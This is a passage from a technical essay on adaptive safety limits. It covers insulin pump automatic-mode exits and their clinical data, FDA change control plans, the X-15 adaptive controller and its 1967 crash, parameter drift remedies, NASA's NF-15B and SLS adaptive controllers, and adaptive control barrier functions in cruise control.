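| Insulin delivery at its minimum | 2.5 hours | The wearer needs roughly the usual amount of insulin, and the sensor is not reading too low. |
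| Insulin delivery at its maximum | 4 hours | Insulin is reaching the body and working as usual, and the sensor is not reading too high. |
| Sensor appears to be reading too low | None | The sensor is accurate. |
| Fingerstick blood test differs from the sensor by 35% or more | None | The sensor is accurate. |
| No sensor data | 5 minutes | The algorithm has current readings. |

Four hours at maximum delivery means glucose readings have stayed high despite the most basal insulin the algorithm is allowed to give. The wearer may be ill or may have eaten without entering the meal, or the insulin may be leaking out. But if the sensor is reading too high, every further hour at the maximum pushes the wearer towards hypoglycaemia. The algorithm cannot distinguish these cases using sensor data alone. A fingerstick test can show whether the sensor is wrong, so the pump prompts the wearer to do one.

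While it waits, the pump switches to a fallback that Medtronic calls Safe Basal. It delivers insulin at a constant rate based on past deliveries, not current readings. If the wearer has not resolved the problem after 90 minutes, the pump changes to manual mode. Some alarms, including one for blocked insulin flow and one for high glucose, end automatic mode directly.

Suppose the wearer underestimates a late dinner and the pump reaches maximum delivery at 11 pm. At 3 am it alerts the wearer to do a fingerstick test. If the wearer sleeps through the alert, the pump will be in manual mode by 4:30 am. Manual mode can suspend insulin when glucose is low or about to become low, but Medtronic's *Exiting Auto Mode* explains that the wearer has to turn this feature on in a menu after the pump leaves automatic mode. Until then, manual mode offers less protection against hypoglycaemia than automatic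 mode did.

### How long people stayed in automatic mode

In Medtronic's main trials, participants used automatic mode most of the time. The trial behind the 670G's approval followed 94 adults and 30 adolescents for three months and compared their results with their own earlier ones. Adults spent a median of 88.0% of the time in automatic mode, and adolescents 75.8% (Carlson, Sherr and colleagues, 2022, *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System*). Time in range, the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, rose by 5.0 percentage points in adults and 6.8 in adolescents.

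A similar trial in younger children, *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children 7–13 Years*, found a median of 80.6%. Its investigators thought the children did slightly better than adolescents because the protocol required their parents to take part. The pumps still left automatic mode 5.8 times a week on average, often because glucose had been high for too long. No child had severe hypoglycaemia during the study.

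Clinics that followed ordinary patients saw much lower use. Lal, Basina and colleagues (2019), in *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, enrolled 84 people who were starting on the 670G at a Stanford clinic and obtained follow-up data from 79 of them, aged 9 to 61. Nearly all of those with first-week data had started automatic mode successfully. By three months at least 22 of the 79 (28%) had stopped using it, and by twelve months 26 (33%) had. Sixteen of these 26 gave sensor problems as the reason, three had trouble obtaining supplies, three feared hypoglycaemia, two preferred injections and two stopped because of sports.

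Young people had particular difficulty. Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2020) describes an observational study of children and young adults by Berget and colleagues at a Colorado diabetes centre. After six months, about half still used automatic mode, and 30% had stopped using the system altogether. Berget blamed the "high workload" that users felt the system required. The Endocrine Society's *New hybrid closed loop insulin pump proves hard to use* (2019) reports that nearly one-fifth of first-time users in a Boston Children's Hospital study stopped, mainly because they struggled with the technical demands.

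*Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* reviewed the records of 71 children with an average age of 12. The share of time they spent in automatic mode fell from 78% after four weeks to 69% at three months and 63% at six months. Sensor use fell much less over the same period, from 85% to 79%, so the children mostly kept wearing the sensor while using the automation less. Six children stopped using automatic mode within six months and four more did so later, 14% in all.

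The limbic reported on a larger US study of 276 children and adults, in which use of automatic mode varied with age. People aged 60 or over used it 85% of the time and those aged 26 to 49 used it 79%, and both groups kept this up for a year. Among under-18s and people aged 18 to 25, use was 71% and declined.

The studies used different definitions of stopping and different follow-up periods, which may explain part of the spread from 14% to 33%. In every study, a substantial minority stopped using a mode that had worked well in trials. Trial participants had agreed to frequent checks and had research staff to help them, so the trials were poorly suited to predicting how many people would later stop.

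### What an exit costs

Each exit condition protects the wearer from a danger, but staying in automatic mode takes work. The wearer of a 670G has to calibrate the sensor with a fingerstick test at least every 12 hours, and Medtronic recommends three or four tests a day. The pump also prompts for a test when it has been at one of its bounds for too long, sometimes at night. A 2024 review, *Closed-loop systems*, lists sensor error alerts, excess alarms and the work of calibration among the main reasons people stopped using the 670G. A strict limit can therefore lead people to stop using automatic mode, where it would have protected them.

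A Medtronic-funded analysis reported by Physician's Weekly (2020) gives a rough idea of what users lose when their pumps leave automatic mode. Among 51,254 people with data from both modes, time in range was 69.9% with automatic mode on and 60.9% with it off, a difference of more than two hours a day. They also spent less time with low glucose when the mode was on. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of automatic mode, because manual periods often begin when high glucose or a failing sensor causes the pump to exit it.

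If a is the time in range in automatic mode, m the time in range in manual mode and p the share of time in automatic mode, a person's overall time in range is:

p·a + (1 − p)·m

With the Australian children's 63% use after six months, the formula gives an overall time in range of about 66.6%. Suppose looser limits raised use to 90% but made automatic control less accurate. Overall time in range would still rise as long as time in range in automatic mode stayed above 67.2%, 2.7 points lower than before. In a trial that measured only the periods in automatic mode, the same change would appear as a loss.

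The formula leaves out severe hypoglycaemia, and a single seizure can matter more than many hours in range. Medtronic's engineers also had no earlier commercial system to learn from when they set the 670G's limits. Its trials recorded no severe hypoglycaemia in automatic mode, which could mean that the limits prevented it or that they were tighter than necessary.

*The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes*, a review, reports that people with a higher HbA1c (a measure of average blood glucose over roughly three months) tended to use the automation less, although they stood to gain more from it. The review suggests that they may have found it too much work to keep the system running. The limits may also have contributed directly, since someone whose glucose is often high will reach the four-hour limit more often.

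It is harder to tell how many people stopped using automatic mode because of the limits themselves. "Sensor problems" in the Stanford study could include a sensor that kept failing as well as one that kept needing calibration. A better sensor might have kept some of these people in automatic mode without any change to the limits.

### Looser limits in the 780G

Medtronic changed the algorithm in its next system, the MiniMed 780G, to reduce exits from automatic mode. The pump can stay in that mode longer when glucose is high or low, according to *Glycemic outcomes of Advanced Hybrid Closed Loop system in children and adolescents*. It can also deliver correction boluses itself, whereas the 670G could adjust only the basal flow and left those boluses to the wearer. High glucose is therefore more likely to come down before any time limit runs out.

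*Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* describes the limits on the algorithm's new power to give automatic corrections. The algorithm gives them only when the basal flow is at its maximum and glucose is above 120 mg/dL. Before each one, it predicts whether the dose would bring glucose below 79 mg/dL within two hours. The corrections may not exceed 8% of the wearer's total daily insulin in 45 minutes, which is 4 units for someone who uses 50 units a day. The algorithm recalculates that daily total every 24 hours from what the pump delivered.

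Because the cap is a percentage, it rises and falls with the wearer's recent insulin use. If the daily total rises from 50 to 60 units, the cap rises from 4 to 4.8. The fixed percentage alone would not stop the dose from drifting slowly upward, so the glucose prediction is an important second check. Wearers can also get around the algorithm by entering carbohydrates they have not eaten, so that the pump recommends a larger bolus, but Medtronic advises against this.

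Exits became much rarer with the new algorithm, which Carlson and colleagues tested for about three months in 157 people aged 14 to 75. Participants spent 94.9% of the time in automatic mode and had 1.2 exits a week, most often because they had turned the mode off, had not calibrated the sensor or had let it expire. The trial used the older sensor that needs calibration, so the improvement cannot be due to newer sensors. *Glycemic Outcomes During Early Use of the MiniMed™ 780G* reports that more than 36,000 ordinary users with a calibration-free sensor averaged about 0.1 exits a day and spent over 90% of the time in automatic mode.

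Glucose control also improved. In the trial by Carlson and colleagues, time in range rose from 68.8% to 74.5%, and time below 70 mg/dL fell from 3.3% to 2.3%. The trial had no control group, and more than half of the participants had already been using a hybrid closed-loop system.

*A comparison of two hybrid closed-loop systems in adolescents and young adults* (FLAIR Study Group, 2021) compares the algorithms more fairly because it tested both on the same people. The trial assigned 113 people aged 14 to 29 to use each algorithm for 12 weeks, in random order, with the same pump and sensor throughout.

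| | Before the trial | 670G algorithm | 780G algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 57% | 63% | 67% |
| Daytime above 180 mg/dL | 42% | 37% | 34% |
| Time below 54 mg/dL | 0.46% | 0.50% | 0.46% |
| Severe hypoglycaemic events | not compared | 0 | 1 |

The investigators judged the one severe event unrelated to the treatment, but severe events are too rare for a trial of this size to compare their rates between algorithms. Each algorithm was used for about 26 person-years, and even with no severe events in that time, the true rate could still be one every nine years per person. Carlson and colleagues saw no severe hypoglycaemia in 39 person-years with automatic corrections switched on, but the true rate could still be one event every 13 years per person. They also excluded the people most at risk, those with recent severe episodes and those who cannot feel when their glucose is low.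 Time below 54 mg/dL is more informative, and it was no higher with the new algorithm.

*Safety and Glycemic Outcomes of the MiniMed 780G System*, a later study that tested the pump with a newer sensor, did find a small increase in low glucose among 7- to 17-year-olds. Their time below 70 mg/dL rose from 1.6% to 1.9%, while their time in range rose from 54.4% to 71.4%. Adults gained nearly 14 percentage points of time in range with no significant change in low glucose.

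FLAIR cannot show how much of the improvement came from the longer time limits. The new algorithm also had adjustable glucose targets and automatic corrections, and participants used more insulin with it, 55 units a day compared with 50, as McDermid (2020) reports in *FLAIR*. The corrections supplied 36% of all bolus insulin. Bergenstal, who presented the results, showed data from individual users whose corrections made up for meals they had not entered. The corrections may well explain most of the gain in glucose control. To measure the effect of the limits alone, researchers would have to run one algorithm with two sets of exit times.

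### Changing an algorithm after authorisation

Neither pump changes the limits at which it leaves automatic control. The 780G's daily retuning follows a rule that regulators reviewed as part of the device, whereas a longer time limit would change the device itself. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

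A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review certain changes to a device in advance. Congress created the legal basis for these plans in 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Once the FDA has authorised a plan together with the device, the manufacturer can make the changes as the plan specifies without another submission.

The FDA explains what it expects in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

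- The description of modifications names the specific changes and says whether they will apply to all devices or differ between sites or patients.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software where necessary, test each change and release it, including the results a change must achieve.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes in combination, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

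For a pump, a plan might allow the manufacturer to extend the four-hour limit at maximum delivery to five or six hours if tests showed no increase in time below 54 mg/dL. This would be bounded adaptation by the manufacturer, within the authorised plan. Experience with the 670G suggests that the tests should also measure how many people leave automatic mode and what happens to their glucose afterwards. Otherwise the tests could miss the main benefit of a looser limit.

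A manufacturer cannot use such a plan to change a device's intended use, for example by turning a pump for type 1 diabetes into a device that diagnoses diabetes. It also cannot rely on the plan to release a change that is not in the plan or fails its tests. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission. Vague permissions, such as "improve the algorithm as new data arrive", do not qualify, because the FDA wants changes specific enough for the manufacturer to test.

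The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems that keep learning after they go on the market. Under Article 43(4), changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the initial conformity assessment do not count as a "substantial modification", so they do not require a new assessment.

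## Adaptive flight control from the X-15 to the Space Launch System

Aerospace engineers began testing adaptive controllers in the 1950s, and an early design contributed to a fatal crash. Adaptive flight controllers adjust a control gain or a neural network's correction, not a safety limit. A gain is the number by which a controller multiplies an error to decide how far to move a control surface. The methods for bounding a gain apply equally to an adapted safety limit, because in both cases measurements change a number that safety depends on.

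An aircraft's controller needs different gains in different flight conditions, because even a large movement of the tail surfaces has little effect at high altitude, while the same movement at high speed in dense air can turn the aircraft violently. The X-15, a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968, met both extremes within minutes. The dynamic pressure, a measure of how hard the oncoming air pushes, ranged from almost zero to about 90 kPa, according to NASA Flight Research Center's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971). Two of the three X-15s used fixed gains. The third, the X-15-3, had the MH-96, a controller built by Minneapolis Honeywell that set its own gains.

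### How the MH-96 set its gain

The MH-96 repeated four steps continuously for each axis of rotation. In pitch and roll they were:

1. A simple model converted the pilot's stick movement into the rate at which the aircraft should rotate.
2. Gyroscopes measured the actual rate. The controller multiplied the difference by the gain and moved the control surfaces accordingly.
3. A filter picked out any oscillation at the frequency at which the control loop would start to shake if the gain were too high.
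4. The controller compared the size of this oscillation with a fixed threshold. It lowered the gain if the oscillation was larger and raised it if the oscillation was smaller.

Any such loop oscillates when its gain exceeds a threshold, called the critical gain, because the corrections arrive late and overshoot. The MH-96 was designed to keep its gain close to this threshold, which gave the quickest response the aircraft could achieve. The design required neither accurate data on the aircraft's aerodynamics nor airspeed measurements.

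The method relied on this oscillation appearing whenever the gain was near critical and having no other cause. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, describe how both assumptions failed in flight. Turbulence, structural vibration, electrical noise and the pilot's movements all contained some of the same frequency, so the controller lowered the gain unnecessarily. Large, slow signals could saturate the electronics and hide a real oscillation, and the gain then rose past the critical value. The control surfaces swung faster until they reached their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second, where the oscillation sustained itself in what engineers call a limit cycle.

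The gain had a fixed minimum and maximum. At the minimum, the aircraft still handled acceptably in the atmosphere. The maximum suited near-empty space but was far above the critical gain in dense air, so the bounds allowed values that were dangerous in some conditions, as the friction range did in the stopping-distance example. On two flights, the X-15-3 briefly became uncontrollable in roll, partly because the pitch gain was at its maximum.

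The MH-96 was nevertheless a good controller on most of its 65 flights. During re-entry it damped the aircraft's oscillations earlier than the fixed-gain system did, and NASA considered it better for flights out of the atmosphere. In most other phases of flight, pilots rated the two systems about equally.

### The flight of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams flew the X-15-3 on its last flight, a climb to about 250,000 feet (76 km) with several experiments on board. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstructed the sequence of events from the flight records in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*.

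| Minutes and seconds after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 | At about 90,000 feet (27 km), an electric motor in a wing-tip experiment starts arcing and disturbs the aircraft's electrical system. |
| 1:21 | Adams reports warning lights for the flight computer and instruments. |
| 1:33 | He begins a planned rocking of the wings, which goes too far. The nose starts drifting slowly to the right. |
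| 2:21 | He reports losing the pitch and roll dampers. |
| 2:44 | Ground control puts the peak altitude at about 261,000 feet (80 km). |
| 2:58 | He switches to direct manual control of the thrusters. |
| 3:46 | The electrical disturbance ends. |
| 3:54 | He reports a spin. |
| 4:23 | The aircraft comes out of the spin into an upside-down dive. |
| 4:30 | The MH-96 enters a limit cycle. |
| 4:47 | The aircraft begins to break up. |

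The electrical noise first drove the gain too low. This would have mattered little within the atmosphere, but the MH-96 also used the gain to control when the thrusters were available. These are small rockets that turn the aircraft where the air is too thin for its tail to do so. A gain near the maximum normally meant thin air, so the system armed the thrusters when the average gain rose to 90% and disarmed them when it fell to 60%. Because the noise held the gain down, the thrusters were off for most of the flight above the atmosphere.

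Engineers had seen a similar fault during development, when a sharp stick movement could lower the gain enough to disengage the thrusters. They added a filter and changed the switching rule, which fixed the problem for stick movements but did not protect against electrical noise.

Adams had no indicator showing that the thrusters were off. According to Thompson and Welsh, the thrusters happened to come back on each time he was due to perform a manoeuvre, so the aircraft responded when he tested it. After switching to manual control, he apparently misread a two-mode display and turned the nose further from the direction of flight. By 240,000 feet (73 km) the aircraft was flying sideways, and it began to spin.

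During the spin, large commands and fast rotation hid the oscillation that would normally have lowered the gains, and they all rose to their maximum. When the aircraft left the spin at about 120,000 feet (37 km), it was falling into denser air, where the gain should have dropped quickly. Instead the gain stayed too high, and the tail surfaces swung back and forth through 20 degrees at their maximum speed. The same surfaces controlled pitch and roll, so Adams lost effective control of both. The aircraft broke up at around 60,000 feet (18 km), and he was killed.

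### The dispute over the controller's part

Thompson and Welsh wrote that adaptation "cannot be absolved", since in theory it should have coped with such practical complications, but they did not consider it the sole cause. Faster actuators or separate surfaces for pitch and roll would also have prevented the final loss of control. They noted that the X-15s with fixed gains had handled satisfactorily beyond Mach 6, and advised designers to choose an adaptive system only if it had distinct advantages over a good, simpler one.

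Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, focus on how the controller and the aircraft's dynamics might together have caused the crash. Their earlier conference paper, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, simulated the crash. In the simulation, one of the two tail surfaces suddenly loses 80% of its effectiveness. The aircraft drifts about 15 degrees off its heading, leaves its planned path near the peak and falls into a spinning dive while the adaptive gain oscillates. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller with a proof of stability, the simulated aircraft completed its flight despite the same fault. They concluded that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller.

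The simulation shows that the MH-96 could fail after a sudden loss of control power and that a better design could survive it. It is weaker evidence about the crash. The electrical noise affected the flight mainly through the gain and the thrusters, but the simulated controls do not include thrusters. An automatic controller replaces the pilot and follows the planned path, whereas Adams misread his display. The simulation also does not reproduce the excessive wing rocking or the recovery from the spin.

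Dennehy, Orr and colleagues reviewed the accident again for NASA in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (2014) and call it the only fatal accident of a crewed vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. In *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (2014), Orr, Statler and Barshi stress how electrical, control and instrument failures together affected the pilot's decisions. In their human-factors analysis, Barshi and colleagues trace the accident to management's failure to require environmental tests of the experiment, and to the fact that neither the aircraft's design nor ground control warned Adams. One member of the ground team had noticed unusual servo movements, but the flight controller kept telling Adams that he looked "real good".

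Barshi and colleagues still list the MH-96's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain as a contributing factor, and attribute the break-up to the loads from that oscillation. They believe Adams could probably have prevented it by switching the MH-96 off when he took manual control, and that ground control could very likely have saved the flight by aborting it earlier.

The NASA account fits the recorded events better because it explains why the thrusters were off and why the heading error grew unnoticed. Both groups had a professional interest in the question. Dydek and colleagues were presenting a replacement controller. Orr also works on flight control for NASA's Space Launch System, according to ACGSC's *X 15 lecture agenda*, and that rocket's adaptive controller uses ideas from the MH-96. Both groups agree that the MH-96 made the final dive unrecoverable, and they differ mainly over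 whether it also caused the initial problem.

### Parameter drift and its remedies

An adaptive gain can reach a bad value without any major fault. NASA's engineers found on the ground simulator that looseness in the X-15's control linkages could hide the telltale oscillation while the aircraft was steady. The gain then rose gradually above the critical value, and the controls shook when a disturbance came.

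Many later adaptive controllers change a parameter θ in proportion to a measured error d:

θ̇ = γd

Here θ̇ is the rate at which θ changes, and γ sets the speed of adaptation. If a wrong value of θ causes the error, the error shrinks as θ improves, and the adaptation stops. But a slightly biased sensor produces an error that no value of θ can remove, so the error keeps changing θ in the same direction, which is called parameter drift. If θ starts at 0, with γ = 1 and a constant error of d = 0.01, it reaches 10 after 1,000 seconds.

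Engineers have three standard remedies:

- **Projection** keeps θ inside a fixed set, such as the range from θ_min to θ_max. The rule remains θ̇ = γd, except that θ̇ = 0 when θ is at a bound and the error would push it out. With an upper bound of 0.5, θ stops there after 50 seconds.
- **Leakage** pulls θ back towards a nominal value θ₀: θ̇ = γd − σ(θ − θ₀). If θ₀ = 0, this becomes θ̇ = γd − σθ, and θ settles where the push and the pull balance, at γd/σ. With σ = 0.01, it settles near 1.
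- **A dead zone** ignores errors up to a threshold d₀: θ̇ = γd if |d| > d₀, and θ̇ = 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 0.02, θ does not move at all.

The remedies differ more when the persistent error turns out to be ten times larger than the designer expected.

| Remedy | θ after 1,000 s with d = 0.01 | θ after 1,000 s with d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 |
| Projection at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
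| Leakage with σ = 0.01 | 1 | 10 |
| Dead zone of 0.02 | 0 | 100 |

Only projection gives a bound that does not depend on the size of the error. It prevents harm if every value in the permitted set is safe, which was not true of the MH-96's range of gains. Leakage also pulls θ away from a correct value. If θ has adapted to real damage and the error disappears, half of the adjustment leaks away in about 69 seconds at σ = 0.01, and the error starts to return.

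Designers can combine the methods. In the replacement X-15 controller, Dydek and colleagues use a leakage term that is zero while the parameters stay below a preset size and grows when they exceed it, so the parameters can adapt freely within the normal range but cannot grow without bound.

Projection, leakage and dead zones need more care when applied to a safety limit. Suppose a car computes its stopping distance from a friction estimate, θ. Projection keeps θ within the fixed range of 0.1 to 0.7. Leakage should pull θ towards a cautious value, so that the car gradually widens its gap when it lacks good evidence about the road. A dead zone of 0.05 would leave an estimate of 0.35 uncorrected on a road where the true value is 0.3, and that error was enough to cause a collision in the earlier example. The same applies to adaptive control barrier functions, which adjust a safety limit as the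 system learns about its own physics.

### A neural network on the NF-15B

NASA later tested an adaptive neural network on the NF-15B, a heavily modified fighter with canards, small extra wings ahead of the main ones. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* describes flights that tested the network with a simulated failure. A conventional controller flew the aircraft, and the network added a correction to its commands. The network only multiplied each input by an adjustable weight and added up the results.

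NASA combined all three remedies. The learning rule had a leakage term that acted only while there was an error. Engineers measured the errors during fairly aggressive simulated manoeuvres with no failures, and set the dead zones at 120% of those values. They also limited the size of each weight. A separate processor with its own limits and safety monitors handled flight-critical control.

The team simulated a failure by changing a multiplier on the canards' response to angle of attack. The multiplier was normally 1.0. Negative values made the aircraft less stable, and at −1.75 without adaptation, it was close to becoming unstable in pitch.

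NASA could calculate two stability margins from the pilots' test manoeuvres. The gain margin here is how far the loop's gain could fall before the aircraft became unstable, and the phase margin is how much extra lag the loop could tolerate.

| Canard multiplier | Gain margin without adaptation | Gain margin with adaptation | Phase margin without adaptation | Phase margin with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
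| −0.50 | 5.3 dB | 6.3 dB | 47.3° | 47.1° |
| −1.00 | 3.1 dB | 6.5 dB | 41.3° | 47.3° |
| −1.25 | 2.5 dB | 4.6 dB | 27.6° | 41.3° |
| −1.50 | 1.7 dB | 5.0 dB | 17.4° | 46.3° |

At the −1.50 setting, the gain could fall by only 18% without adaptation but by 44% with it. The network made little difference for the mildest failure, as it should when the conventional controller can handle the failure. The aircraft's response also came closer to its designers' target but did not fully meet it. At the time of Bosworth's report, NASA had flown the −1.75 setting only without adaptation.

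The main weakness was that, after the more severe failures, the weights did not settle and kept changing with further manoeuvres. At the −1.50 setting, one weight reached its lower limit of −0.5 when the pilot repeated a frequency sweep, moving the stick back and forth faster and faster. The aircraft could not keep up with the fast movements, and the network adjusted its weights to correct the resulting error. Pilots do not fly such sweeps in normal service, but Bosworth warns that a sudden evasive manoeuvre or a gust could have a similar effect.

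The continued adaptation made the aircraft follow its commands more closely but also raised the loop's gain. This reduced the stability margin at high frequencies and could eventually have set the structure vibrating. The network had no measurement of the margin, so it would have responded only once oscillations had begun. Bosworth suggests including the margin in the adaptation, or letting the desired response become less demanding after a failure. NASA had limited the network's weights to restrict its authority in early flight tests, but such limits do not guarantee an adequate margin at every permitted combination of weights.

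### The Space Launch System's adaptive controller

Strictly fixed gains have also been associated with losses. In 1995, engineers had the wrong vibration frequency for a Conestoga rocket. Its controller responded to the vibration by moving the engine nozzle back and forth until the hydraulic fluid ran out, and the rocket was lost. A Delta III also ran out of hydraulic fluid and was lost in 1998 after another modelling error. In *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control*, VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues (2023) suggest that an adaptive controller like the one they developed for the Space Launch System, NASA's rocket for the Artemis Moon missions, might have prevented both losses.

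Its main controller uses gains that engineers schedule before launch for each part of the ascent. The adaptive controller multiplies the resulting command by a factor k, which is normally 1. In simplified form, k changes according to:

k̇/c = Kₑyₑ − Kₛyₛ − (k − 1)

The constant c sets the speed of adaptation. The first term raises k when the rocket responds more sluggishly than a reference model predicts. The second lowers k when the commands to the engine nozzles oscillate quickly, which may come from a bending structure or sloshing fuel. The designers took this idea from the MH-96 and a related controller for the X-20 spaceplane. The last term is leakage towards 1, which returns the rocket to its scheduled gains after a disturbance. A filter removes constant errors from the first term, because otherwise a large, steady error could hold k at its upper limit.

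The MH-96 raised its gain until the aircraft was about to oscillate, whereas the new controller is supposed to keep its gain near 1 unless something is wrong. The team's guiding principle was to make the rocket more robust but "do no harm", and they kept the option to turn the adaptation off.

*Evaluating the Stability of NASA's Space Launch System with Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall, 2017) assessed a design in which k could vary only between 0.5 and 2.0. NASA's guideline for conventional controllers is a gain margin of 6 dB in both directions, which means that a rocket behaving as modelled should remain stable even if its gain halves or doubles. The adaptive controller can therefore use as much as the whole margin. This outer bound is better founded than the MH-96's, but engineers also need the margin to cover errors in their model, and any unnecessary movement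 of k away from 1 uses some of it up. The margin also applies only to a constant gain, so the team separately examined how large a changing gain the rocket could tolerate.

The stability proof applies to a modified form of the error term and the leakage, but the team had no comparable proof for the term that reacts to oscillation. Ordinary simulations barely tested the adaptive part because the scheduled gains could handle the usual variations, so the engineers added extreme cases intended to break the controller. In simulation, adaptation increased the gain margin by 5 dB on average. The 2017 assessment acknowledges that there could be unidentified failure scenarios.

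NASA also installed the controller in an F/A-18 fighter and flew 95 trajectories that imitated the rocket's ascent. In some tests, the team deliberately made one of the aircraft's structural vibrations unstable, and the adaptive controller suppressed it. These flights tested the controller under much harsher conditions than a normal launch would, although on a very different vehicle.

The rocket first flew on 16 November 2022, on the uncrewed Artemis I mission. During the ascent, k generally stayed within 10% of 1. It moved further from 1 in yaw between about 110 and 130 seconds after launch, when the thrust of the two side boosters was falling unevenly. The engineers had expected this, and k remained well within the range from their simulations. Adaptation in roll was more active than predicted, and later analysis pointed to friction in the bearings that let the main engines swivel.

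Artemis II launched in April 2026 and carried four astronauts around the Moon and back safely (NASA, 2026). Their safe return alone does not show how much k changed or whether the rocket needed it to change. The detailed record from Artemis I supports the claim that adaptation does no harm on a normal ascent. The evidence that adaptation would save a rocket whose behaviour differs greatly from the model still comes from simulations and the F/A-18 flights.

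## Vehicle control with unknown physical parameters

A control barrier function turns a safety limit into a condition on a vehicle's controls, so that engineers can prove the vehicle will stay within the limit. The proof uses a model of the vehicle with parameters, such as mass and air resistance, that engineers may know only roughly. Adaptive versions estimate these parameters while the vehicle is moving, using the same mathematics as adaptive flight control.

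### The barrier condition in cruise control

Adaptive cruise control drives at the speed the driver has chosen unless the car ahead is too close. Taylor and Ames (2019), in *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, require a gap of at least 1.8 seconds of travel. If D is the gap in metres and v the speed in metres per second, the spare gap is

h = D − 1.8v

and the car is in its safe set as long as h ≥ 0. At 20 m/s, it needs a gap of 36 m.

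A control barrier function is a function like this h, which is non-negative on the safe set, provided that the vehicle always has some control available that satisfies

ḣ ≥ −α(h)

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = h. A car with 10 m to spare may then lose up to 10 m of spare gap per second, and a car with nothing to spare may not lose any. The spare gap can therefore shrink towards zero but cannot become negative. If the cruise control's wheel force would break the condition, the safety filter applies the nearest force that satisfies it.

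The filter needs a model to calculate ḣ. If the car ahead drives at speed v₀, the gap changes at the rate v₀ − v. The car's own speed changes at the rate (u − R)/m, where u is the wheel force, m the mass and R the resistance from the air and the tyres. With α(h) = h, the condition becomes an upper limit on the force:

u ≤ R + (m/1.8)(v₀ − v + h)

Resistance slows a car, so a filter that overestimates it permits too much driving force. Kamaldar (2026), in *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty*, simulates a 1,650 kg car whose resistance in newtons is 7 + 6v + 5v² at a speed of v m/s, which is 2,127 N at 20 m/s. Suppose the filter uses twice the true resistance, the car ahead drives at 20 m/s, and the driver wants to go faster. When both cars are at 20 m/s and the gap is the minimum required, the filter allows 4,254 N, so the car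 accelerates at 1.3 m/s² when it should hold its speed. The gap settles at 33.7 m, 2.3 m less than required, yet the filter calculates throughout that the car meets the condition being enforced.

### The worst case and a bound that learning has narrowed

Engineers can avoid this error by making the condition hold for every parameter value in a known range. In cruise control, this robust condition uses the lowest resistance the car could meet. Like the 214 m gap in the stopping-distance example, the condition is safe only if the true value lies in the range.

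A system with one dimension shows what happens when it does not. Let x be a vehicle's distance from a boundary that it must not cross, so that x ≥ 0 is safe, and let

ẋ = θ + u

where θ is an unknown push, for example from the wind, and u is the speed the vehicle adds. Take h = x and α(h) = 2h. If engineers assume that θ is never below L, the smallest control that satisfies the condition for every such θ is

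u = −L − 2x

Suppose the vehicle always applies this smallest control because its task draws it towards the boundary. Then ẋ = θ − L − 2x, and x settles at (θ − L)/2.

| Assumed lowest value L | Actual θ | x settles at |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 1 |
| −2 | −2 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | −0.5 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| −0.5 | −2 | −0.75 |

With L = −2 and no wind, the vehicle stays a full unit from the boundary, which is a drawback of preparing for the worst case. If θ falls to −3, the assumption is false and the vehicle crosses the boundary.

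The last two rows describe a vehicle that has measured θ near 0 for some time and has narrowed its bound to −0.5, which lets it operate four times closer to the boundary. But if θ falls to −2, x settles at −0.75, whereas the original bound would have kept x at or above 0. Only the narrower bound that the vehicle had learned was wrong, as when the car on ice overestimated its friction.

Measurements show past values of θ, so engineers also need an assumption about how θ can change to narrow the bound for the future. If θ is constant, the vehicle can keep the narrower bound permanently. If θ can change by at most r per second, the bound has to move back towards its original value at that rate after each measurement. With r = 0.5, a bound of −0.5 must return to −2 over three seconds unless new measurements arrive. If θ can jump to any value in the original range, past measurements do not justify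 narrowing the bound.

A monitor that restores the original bound after a jump in θ would have to act very quickly. If θ jumps from 0 to −2 while the vehicle waits at x = 0.25, the vehicle crosses the boundary after 0.14 seconds.

### How adaptive barrier functions account for estimation error

Taylor and Ames replace the fixed range with an estimate θ̂ that the controller updates as the vehicle moves. For a single parameter, their proof follows the quantity

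H = h − (θ − θ̂)²/(2γ)

where γ, the adaptation gain, sets how fast the estimate changes. The term they subtract is never negative, so h is at least as large as H, and the vehicle is safe as long as H does not fall below zero. They choose the update rule for θ̂ so that the unknown error cancels out of the rate of change of H. The controller can then keep H from falling by using the estimate alone.

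H must also start at zero or above. This requires a known bound c on the initial estimation error and a gain of at least c²/(2h₀), where h₀ is the initial value of h. A vehicle that starts closer to its safety limit therefore has to adapt faster. With c = 2, the gain must be at least 2 if h₀ = 1 and at least 20 if h₀ = 0.1.

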